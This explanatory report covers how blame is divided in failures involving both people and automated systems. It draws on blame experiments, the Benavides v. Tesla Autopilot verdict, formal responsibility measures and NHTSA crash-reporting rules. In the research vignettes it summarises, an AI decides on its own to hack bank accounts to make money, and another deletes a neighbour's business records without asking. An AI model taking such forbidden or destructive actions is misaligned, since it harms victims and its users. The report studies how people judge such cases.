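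The comparison works only if the cases are similar. Cooper describes a British inquiry into deaths after surgery that used the first operation each surgeon performed every day as a comparison case. The organisers realised too late that many surgeons schedule their simpler operations early, so they planned to switch to each surgeon's most recent case of 15 chosen procedures. An investigator who compared a fatal alert at the end of a night shift with alerts from quiet mornings would make the same mistake, and the nurse would look more careless than she was.

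## Experiments on who is blamed when a person and a machine both err

An investigator who has corrected for hindsight must still decide how much of a mixed failure to attribute to the operator and how much to the machine. Psychologists have studied this division by giving people short invented stories, called vignettes, that vary in who does what. The participants are nearly always members of the public, and they usually rate blame or responsibility, sometimes alongside cause.

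### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with a main driver, who steers, and a second driver, who watches the first and can override. Either driver can be a person or a machine. A car with a machine as main driver and a person watching resembles a Tesla on Autopilot or the Uber test car in Tempe.

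In some stories only the second driver erred, by swerving out of a safe lane and killing a pedestrian. In others both drivers erred, the main driver by continuing toward a pedestrian and the second driver by failing to swerve. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death. The researchers pooled the two ratings.

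When only one driver erred, people mostly blamed that driver, by a margin of 64 points in the first study. Whether that driver was a person or a machine made little difference. When both erred, people blamed the person more than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants who judged shared control | Story | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 paid online workers | Plain text | 16.9 |
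| 2 | 382 paid online workers | Plain text | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 paid online workers | Dilemma: hit one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 paid online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | Mock news article | 2.6 |

In the first two studies, the gap arose because people blamed the machine less when a person was also involved. For the same mistake, they gave a machine that was the main driver 57 points when a person was watching it and 68 when a second machine was. In the second study, they gave a fully automated car with no human driver 75.6 points and a machine supervised by a person 59.5.

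The gap is less stable than the paper's title suggests. Studies 4 and 5 used the same articles and questions, but the gap fell from 10.7 points with online workers to 2.6 with a national sample. The margins of error (6.5 to 15.0 and 0.9 to 4.3) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The national sample still blamed the machine heavily, giving it about 66 points out of 100. Neither study included a machine-only car, so they cannot show whether a person's presence lowered the machine's blame in the wider population.

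Awad and colleagues nevertheless expected juries to be biased towards absolving carmakers, and suggested that federal rules might have to correct this. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that prediction. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury assigned Tesla part of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash, though one verdict cannot refute a claim about juries in general.

### One driver at a time

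Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, reported what looks like the opposite result. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read about crashes that followed a driver's mistake. Those who read about an automated driver blamed it more than others blamed a human driver for the same mistake. The difference was small, and the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. Average blame in the second study was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

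The two results are compatible, because each of Franklin's stories had a single driver. A reader might give a machine 75 points of blame for hitting a pedestrian and a person 70, but lower the machine's score to 60 on learning that a person was supposed to be watching it. Franklin's participants also never compared the two, whereas Awad's rated them side by side. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a similar split in other research, including an experiment in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than a separate, equally severe crash caused by humans. Awad's design is closer to what someone writing up a mixed failure faces, because both parties are involved in the same crash.

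### Drivers who were slow to take over

Awad's second driver could always have saved the pedestrian by swerving. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues in Delft (2022) studied a driver with less opportunity to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, they told 250 people about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

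Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness of the situation 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and rated the driver's ability to take control lower too. But ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They gave the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer. They gave distracted drivers about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones, whether the drivers had chosen the distraction or their minds had wandered.

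The full title describes these as crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", based on other research showing how quickly people who supervise automation lose track of the road. Participants held the daydreamer about as responsible as the driver who decided to read the news, although the objection that the driver created the problem applies only to the news reader. The comparison between short and long distractions is weaker, because the driver in the "long" daydream also loses attention for only "a few seconds".

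The gap in blame between driver and car was far larger than any Awad found, possibly because the Delft car asked the driver to take over, while Awad's machine carried on without asking. If such a request shifts blame to the driver, it may do so even when it comes too late to be useful, like the alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact in Tempe. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment varied the request alone.

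### A colleague or an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied a bank setting rather than cars in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Their four experiments gave a total of 1,801 people a story about an employee and a partner who processed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the partner was a colleague or an AI system. In the story, an internal investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers putting more on the employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

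| Study | Employee | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, falsified finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In one place the paper gives 65.6 instead of 64.6, but 64.6 fits the pooled result.

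Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by saying that people see an AI as less autonomous, or less free to choose, than a person, and so attribute the decision to the person. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points separating the two kinds of team. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and may have adjusted their ratings to match. Ratings of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

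The slider didn't let participants rate both partners as highly responsible, so the ratings can't show whether people blamed the employee more or blamed an AI less than they would a colleague. An even split is also the obvious answer for two employees with the same job. In the story about falsified finances, ratings clustered around the middle when the partner was human (standard deviation 10.8) and were about twice as spread out when it was an AI (22.7). Participants therefore disagreed a good deal about what an AI partner changes, which the average doesn't show.

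The researchers treat an even split as the right answer for both kinds of team. But a bank cannot discipline an AI or ask it to answer for a decision, so a participant could reasonably hold the employee more responsible without thinking the employee did more to cause the error.

All four experiments used imagined bank work, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. People may accept less responsibility for their own mistakes on real tasks. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who did a real task with ChatGPT tended to claim credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors.

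### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about cause and blame separately. Each party had its own 100-point scale, so participants could rate everyone highly. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI 80 for cause and the user 42.

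In a second study, the researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's causal rating rose to 82 and the AI's fell to 62. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the AI was rated 78 and the user 48, about the same as when the AI chose only the method. People seem to have cared much more about who decided to break the law than about who first thought of making money.

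Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the likelihood at 24 out of 100 without the user and 22 without the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They recognised two but-for causes of about equal weight but still rated the user 20 points more causal. The NTSB made a similar choice after the Tempe crash when it named one of two but-for causes as the probable cause.

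A third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. The table compares ratings of a person and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks on orders | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

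Participants rated the person higher in every role, by 13 to 26 points for cause and 20 to 40 for blame. The bias therefore affects judgments of cause as well as blame, which a coder or investigator might have hoped to keep separate. The researchers separately recruited the participants who read the swapped stories. These participants were about seven years older on average, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

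Ratings of the user also depended on what else the story mentioned. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to run safety tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause, even though the user in this version also left the system unsupervised. Ratings of the AI barely changed. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating dropped from 51 to 25, although the user had made the same harmless request.

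Every version involved one fictional crime, and somebody usually broke the law on purpose. That differs from an accident in which an operator looks away while software misreads the road, and nobody intends harm.

### Removing the AI from the verdict

In American courts an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so jurors who blame it must assign that blame elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where people assign it. They taught 199 people a simplified legal definition of fault, which required carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeable harm, and gave each person two of four civil cases.

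One case resembles the failures at Amazon and on Grigorev's website. Two neighbours share a server. The one who manages it has ignored advice to make backups. The other gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI assumes that old data is irrelevant and deletes the first neighbour's business records without asking.

Participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. The answers of three participants who started with the same percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript illustrate the two ways of measuring how the division changed.

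| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company takes over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| One participant's actual second division | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

The proportional row divides each remaining share by the 85 percent that did not belong to the AI, so the user's share becomes 35/85, or 41 percent. Some of the AI's fault "leaked" to the victim or user in 71 of 97 divisions (73 percent) if the baseline is that the company takes on all of it, and in 26 of 95 (27 percent) if the baseline is that the remaining shares grow proportionally.

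The larger figure depends on the assumption that the company should answer for its AI. There are good legal arguments for that, since employers answer for their employees, but about a quarter of the 97 divisions came from two cases that the researchers wrote so that the company contributed nothing to the harm. The smaller figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the humans. The participant in the last row lowered the company's share by 10 points when 15 points had to be reassigned.

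Nguyen and colleagues then taught most participants a rule with a cut-off, such as one that denies victims any compensation once they bear half the fault. These participants moved a share across the cut-off in only 10 of 258 divisions, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned such a rule. One person who did so cut the victim's fault from 50 percent to 49 and gave the same reasons as before. None of those who explained a change mentioned its effect on compensation, so the reasons people write down may not reveal why they changed their numbers.

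The participants all had university degrees, heard no witnesses and did not deliberate. They read one-line notes on what each party could and should have done, which real jurors have to work out for themselves. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have come from participants simply reconsidering their answers.

### The moral crumple zone

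Many of these researchers were looking for a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automation and their press coverage, and argued that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the impact and the technological system stays intact, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

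The Delft study comes closest to testing this. Its participants recognized that a distracted driver was less able to act, but did not hold the driver less responsible. The drop in the machine's blame in Awad's first two studies fits the idea that a person's presence shields the system. But the person in those stories had full power to prevent the death, so the studies did not test what happens when the person has little control. Nguyen's result shows one way a legal rule could shift blame onto a user, though blame also shifted onto victims, who need not be operating anything.

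Other results limit the claim. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen to break the law. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read about a legal decision in which an AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, their rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The high-involvement story gave the person less authority, while the Delft driver kept a formal duty to take over. People may excuse someone whose formal duties have been reduced but blame someone who keeps the same duties and can no longer perform them well. A study that varied duty and ability separately could test this.

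Elish's core argument is that blame is misplaced, and experiments of this kind cannot establish that. Their ratings record only what people think, but judging whether blame is misplaced requires a view about how much a person with limited control deserves. Vasquez is an awkward example because that judgment is hard to make about someone who broke a rule while doing a job that people do badly.

### From short stories to real findings

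The stories leave out most of what an investigation has to establish. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of Awad's paper, reproduces one in which John keeps a two-driver car in an empty lane and Hank overrides him, killing a man in the other lane. Readers learn for certain what each choice would lead to, but not why Hank overrode John. Real accounts of mixed failures are usually vaguer about consequences and give more detail about the people involved. A detail such as a television show streaming on a phone could easily outweigh a three-point gap.

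Reporters often name only one cause for a crash. According to *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, Chinese media reports from 2015 to 2025 gave a single contributing factor for about 80 percent of crashes involving cars with limited automation. They did so for 84 percent of crashes involving other vehicles, so automation does not explain why reporters simplify. Reports mentioned distracted driving far more often when the car was partly automated (29 percent versus 10 percent). Those drivers may have been more distracted, or reporters and police may have been more inclined to look for distraction.

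Jurors get much more information than the participants did, including a company's own documents and expert evidence on what a driver could have seen. They also deliberate, which could correct a small bias or, if most jurors share it, strengthen it. None of these experiments tested which happens, so the percentages they report are a poor guide to what a particular jury will decide.

Professional investigators differ even more from the people sampled in these studies. Lea and colleagues found that clinical experts held hospital staff less responsible than the public did, so lay ratings probably overstate how readily a trained investigator would blame an operator. But the NTSB named drivers in its probable causes for the Williston, Delray Beach and Tempe crashes, and it had detailed reasons that a two-paragraph story cannot supply. Nobody appears to have tested accident investigators by swapping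 the person's and the machine's roles in the same mixed failure, which would show whether they share the public's tendency.

Investigators also choose the facts that lay readers use to assign blame. Someone who reads only a probable cause that names the driver learns of nothing comparable to the missing safety tests in Carro and Lagnado's story, and will probably judge the driver more harshly than someone who reads the whole report.

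## A jury's percentages and the mathematics of causal shares

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a mixed failure, assigning 67 percent to George McGee, the driver of a Tesla, and 33 percent to the company. People in mock-jury experiments divide fault in the same way, but this verdict involved real money. The NTSB ranks causes without assigning percentages, so a verdict like this can look more exact than an NTSB finding.

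### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing off the road.

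*Tesla partly liable in Florida Autopilot trial, jury awards $329M in damages* (O'Kane, 2025) reported that neither McGee nor Autopilot braked in time. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Quimbee's summary of the case for law students. McGee was pressing the accelerator. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups that support Tesla argue that he overrode the car's safety features by doing so.

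Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but a forensic expert they hired recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. But in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reported. Anyone trying to work out what Autopilot contributed would have to start from data like this, which Tesla controlled.

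McGee's inattention was almost certainly a but-for cause, since a driver watching the road would have stopped at the sign. For Tesla the answer depends on which design change one imagines. The plaintiffs proposed three:

- **Software that blocked Autopilot on this kind of road.** McGee might have reached for the phone anyway. But he believed that Autopilot would prevent a crash, so without it he might have left the phone on the floor.
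- **A camera that checked whether he was watching the road.** An alarm might have made him look up, if it sounded early enough.
- **Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.** This might not have worked while he was pressing the accelerator, depending on whether the pedal could override it.

The business groups object that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then in existence would have prevented the crash. This objection is relevant to whether Tesla was at fault for leaving the features out, but it has little bearing on whether they would have saved Benavides Leon, because a feature could have worked even if nobody sold it at the time.

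### The verdict, the sums and the appeal

Eight jurors deliberated for less than a day, according to Newstalk ZB. *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* quotes their finding that Tesla had sold a car "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage". The jurors also found that McGee's negligence was a legal cause, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

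| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | 35 |
| Benavides Leon's father | 24 |
| Angulo | 70 |
| **Compensatory damages** | **129** |
| McGee's 67 percent | 86.43 |
| Tesla's 33 percent | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | 200 |
| **Tesla's total** | **242.57** |

The sums are right, and they explain why some headlines gave $329 million (all the damages) and others $243 million (Tesla's part). McGee does not owe the remaining $86 million because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). He had settled separately with the plaintiffs (Fortune, 2025).

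The jury's percentages determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owes, because the rest is punitive damages, but they could also affect the punitive award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court, if it upholds the verdict, to limit the $200 million punitive award to three times the "net compensatory damages". If that means Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit is about $128 million. If the jury had assigned Tesla 52 percent of the responsibility, the same limit would not have reduced the award.

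Tesla, which had refused to settle for $60 million, argued after the trial that McGee alone had caused the injuries. According to CBT News, it also asked the judge to cut the compensatory damages to $69 million, which would reduce its 33 percent share of them to about $23 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

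Advocates already treat the split as a finding in its own right. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly group, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". But punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave very badly even when someone else is more to blame.

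### What jurors decide when they apportion fault

Under Florida's standard instructions, a defect or a person's negligence is a legal cause if it was a but-for cause of the harm and contributed substantially to it. Jurors decide this before they assign percentages, so this jury had already found two but-for causes by then.

The percentages then divide fault. Florida's jury instructions used to ask what percentage of the total negligence each party had "caused". The Florida Supreme Court (2020) dropped that wording from the product-liability instructions, agreeing with a committee that "it is unclear how a person or entity can 'cause' negligence". Similar instructions now ask jurors what percentage they "apportion to" each party. This is a better description because it refers to what jurors do, not to what happened on the road.

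Jurors must also divide the fault among everyone who contributed, whether or not the plaintiffs sued them. The Florida Supreme Court's *In Re Amendments To Standard Jury Instructions In Civil Cases* cites a 1993 case for this rule. This is why the jury could assign McGee 67 percent of the fault even though he was not a defendant.

If two jurors disagree about the car's speed, the crash data can settle it. But they could agree on the speed, on what Autopilot detected and on what would have happened with each missing feature, and still choose different percentages, such as 33 and 45. More facts about the crash would not settle that disagreement, because the jurors are judging how far each party fell short of what it owed other people, and the law provides no scale for converting that judgment into a percentage.

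The jury assigned the 33 percent to Tesla as a company, not to Autopilot, and it had heard evidence about how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot. A database that recorded "AI: 33 percent" would attribute the conduct of engineers and marketing staff to the software.

### A score for how close a factor came to deciding the outcome

Computer scientists have proposed measures that anyone could calculate from an agreed description of events. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Something that is not a cause scores 0.

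Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

When a mixed failure has two causes, the harm may need both, or either may be enough. In Tempe, the harm probably needed both failures, so k is 0 and the operator and the software each score 1/(0 + 1) = 1. If a nurse sets a drug pump to a lethal dose and a software fault adds a second dose that would have been lethal by itself, neither failure is a but-for cause, because removing one leaves the other. Each becomes a but-for cause only once the other is removed, so k is 1 and each scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

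These scores are not shares, because their total varies from case to case. They add up to 2 in Tempe and 1 at the bedside, and would add up to 5 for a crash that needed five failures. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes in the description. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy each throwing a rock at a bottle, with Suzy's arriving first. If the description records only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0. Suzy's score returns to 1/2 if the analyst excludes the case in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. Similarly, a more detailed log could change an operator's score even if the operator's actions were the same.

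Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the average responsibility score over the situations that a person thought possible beforehand. In a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person who fired the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame can also be calculated from what the person should have known, which is often what lawyers argue about. For McGee, that would require deciding how much he should have known about Autopilot's limits, which the formula does not determine.

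### Shares that add up to one

The Shapley value does produce shares. It comes from game theory, where it divides the gains from cooperation among the participants. To apply it to an accident, an analyst starts with no failures, adds them one at a time, and assigns to each failure any harm that appears when it is added. The analyst then averages each failure's assigned harm over every possible order.

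| | Order | Person adds | Machine adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm needs both failures** | Person, then machine | 0 | 1 |
| | Machine, then person | 1 | 0 |
| | Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Either failure is enough** | Person, then machine | 1 | 0 |
| | Machine, then person | 0 | 1 |
| | Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives an even split in both cases, though they call for different repairs. In Tempe, fixing either failure would probably have been enough. At the bedside, the hospital has to fix both, because fixing only the pump would not save the next patient. Chockler and Halpern's score distinguishes the two cases.

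Shapley shares also depend on how the analyst counts. Suppose that the Key Largo crash needed every failure on the list:

| Failures on the list | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| McGee looked away; Tesla's design allowed it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| McGee looked away and pressed the accelerator; Tesla's design allowed it | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| McGee looked away; Tesla had no road restriction and no camera | 1/3 | 2/3 |

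With three failures, each is added last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. The middle row reproduces the jury's verdict and the bottom row reverses it, though the events are the same. An analyst could prevent this reversal by counting each party once, but then two parties whose failures were both necessary would always split the harm evenly, however many mistakes either had made.

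A more flexible version uses probabilities. Suppose that the crash was certain with both failures and impossible with neither. Let p be the chance that McGee's inattention would have been fatal in a better-designed car, and m the chance that Tesla's design would have been fatal with an attentive driver. McGee's failure adds p when it comes first and 1 − m when it comes second, so his share is:

(p + 1 − m) / 2

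With p at 0.40 and m at 0.06, the share is 1.34 / 2, or 67 percent. The jury's figure could be correct as a Shapley share, but only if p exceeds m by 0.34, and jurors are not instructed to estimate either number. An investigator with good estimates of p and m should publish those, because they show how much each repair would help.

### How much an operator adds to a system's decisions

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, start from the flow of information. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of responsibility as:

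Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is what the automated system detected, worked out and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is how uncertain an observer would be about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left once the observer knew what the system had done, which must come from the person.

Take an AI system that recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half, and a loan officer who follows each kind of recommendation 90 percent of the time. Half the applications still end in approval, so:

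H(Z) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Resp(Z) ≈ 0.47 / 1 = 47 percent

If the officer follows 99 percent of the recommendations, the share falls to about 8 percent. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which a person has the final say over every target. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share fell below 20 percent. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because that person may have full authority but hardly affect what happens. The measure quantifies part of what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

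But the share measures influence, whether or not that influence does any good. A loan officer who overrules one recommendation in ten at random gets the same 47 percent as one who overrules only the bad ones. An officer who checks every application thoroughly and always agrees gets 0, despite being ready to catch a mistake.

The measure is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes that neither the person nor the system changes over time. Douer and Meyer (2023) state in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the measure cannot be calculated for a single past event. It therefore cannot give McGee's share of one crash.

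For single events, they offer two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person's own observations, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew. In their example, a system raises an alarm, but the operator sees strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Together, the alarm and the operator's evidence imply an 8 percent chance of a real problem. The operator ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. The operator's share of the information is 79 percent, yet the decision gets the highest possible score for reasonableness. Keeping the two measures separate guards against outcome bias, since neither depends on how the case ended.

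The information measure works badly for someone who was not looking. A driver with his head under the dashboard observes nothing, so his share of the information is 0 if he gets any information from the car's display. The reasonableness measure might still count against him, but only after an analyst had decided how much picking up the phone was worth to him and how bad it would be to hit someone.

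### Why courts might want percentages anyway

A defender of the jury could accept all this and reply that courts have to divide the damages somehow. Under the older rule that Douer and Meyer describe, a court treats an account as certain if it is even slightly more likely than not, and awards either full damages or nothing. Tesla might then have paid all $129 million or none of it, depending on a small shift in the evidence. Percentages let a court compensate people without pretending that only one party was at fault.

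They can also deter. If carmakers paid nothing whenever a driver was careless, they would have little financial reason to add safeguards against carelessness, such as driver monitoring. The business groups reply that large awards will discourage companies from inventing safety features. The groups have an interest in saying so, because their members would pay such awards, but the worry is reasonable. It is an objection to the size of the award, regardless of what the 33 percent measures.

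This is a good defence of using percentages in court, but it also shows why they should not be used elsewhere. Suppose a camera costs $100 per car and prevents an average of $200 in harm. A company that pays for 33 percent of the harm saves $66 by fitting the camera, which is less than the camera costs. At 60 percent it saves $120, so it gains by fitting the camera. The better percentage for deterrence therefore depends on the price of cameras, although a camera prevents the same crashes whatever its price.

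Compensation also follows its own rules. In the $100 version of the bottle example, Chockler and Halpern note that American courts may let the owner collect the full amount from Suzy if Billy has no money, even though each child scores 1/2. If that rule had applied in Miami, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million without any change in the jury's percentages.

### What to record

A safety database should include the Benavides percentages only as a legal outcome, listed with the court, the parties on the verdict form and the state of the appeal. Nobody should add them up across cases to measure how often AI causes harm. The database should leave out Shapley shares, because an editor can change them by listing one more mistake.

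Douer and Meyer's average could be useful in a system's record as a warning that the people supervising the system hardly affect its decisions. The record should also include the raw override rates and how often the overrides were right.

For each incident, the most useful entries are the answers to the but-for questions, including "unknown". A safety team can use them to work out Chockler and Halpern's k, which shows whether one repair would have been enough. For Key Largo, an editor would record that an attentive driver would almost certainly have prevented the crash. The editor would list the road restriction, the camera and the wider braking on separate lines, each marked "disputed", with the evidence on both sides. If someone later tests a similar car with one of those features, the editor can correct that line without recalculating anyone's share.

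## Reporting rules in the United States and the European Union

An editor can answer but-for questions only about reported incidents. Regulators have begun to require companies to report incidents, but they differ on which ones. In the United States, carmakers and operators of self-driving cars must report certain crashes if the automation was on shortly beforehand, regardless of fault. In the European Union, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report a serious harm if it finds that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. A carmaker can therefore report a mixed failure without deciding what caused it, while an AI provider must first judge whether its system was at least reasonably likely to have caused the harm.

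### The 30-second rule

NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, has required these crash reports since 2021. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. They cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which a driver must supervise, and automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions.

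A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow, and they report most minor crashes monthly.

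If a drunk driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light and goes to hospital, the robotaxi's operator has to report the crash. The company can't wait until it has verified the facts, because an allegation in a news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the five-day reporting period. Failure to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The 30-second window matters because automation often stops just before impact, when the driver grabs the wheel or the software disengages. In Tempe, Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. A rule based only on who was in control at impact could have classed that crash as ordinary human driving. The window also covers crashes in which the driver took over several seconds before impact but had not yet worked out what was happening.

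NHTSA counts a system as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on but it did not turn on. The rule therefore covers crashes in which the driver wrongly believed the car was steering itself, a mixed failure that a simple on-or-off record would miss. NHTSA also receives some irrelevant reports. A driver who switched the system off 30 seconds before a crash may have crashed for unrelated reasons, since a car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile in that time.

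### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA's original order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). An amendment later added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). Since 2025 the five-day deadline has applied to both groups, and companies update a report the following month if they learn something materially new. NHTSA wanted to reduce "unnecessary burdens" while keeping the safety benefits.

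The later deadline probably does little harm, since a company seldom knows much about a crash after one day. The gap in coverage is more worrying. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a ditch and a truck tows it out, the carmaker need not report the crash unless an airbag deployed or someone was hurt badly enough to go to hospital. Yet that crash may provide as much information about the steering as one that injured somebody.

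### Limits of the crash data

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars automatically and learns of 90, while the other relies on complaints and news stories and learns of 30. The second will look three times safer. It also has a reason not to install better data links, because it would then have to report more crashes.

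The order does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drove. A system with 40 crashes in 100 million miles looks worse in a simple count than one with 20 crashes in 10 million miles, although it crashes a fifth as often per mile.

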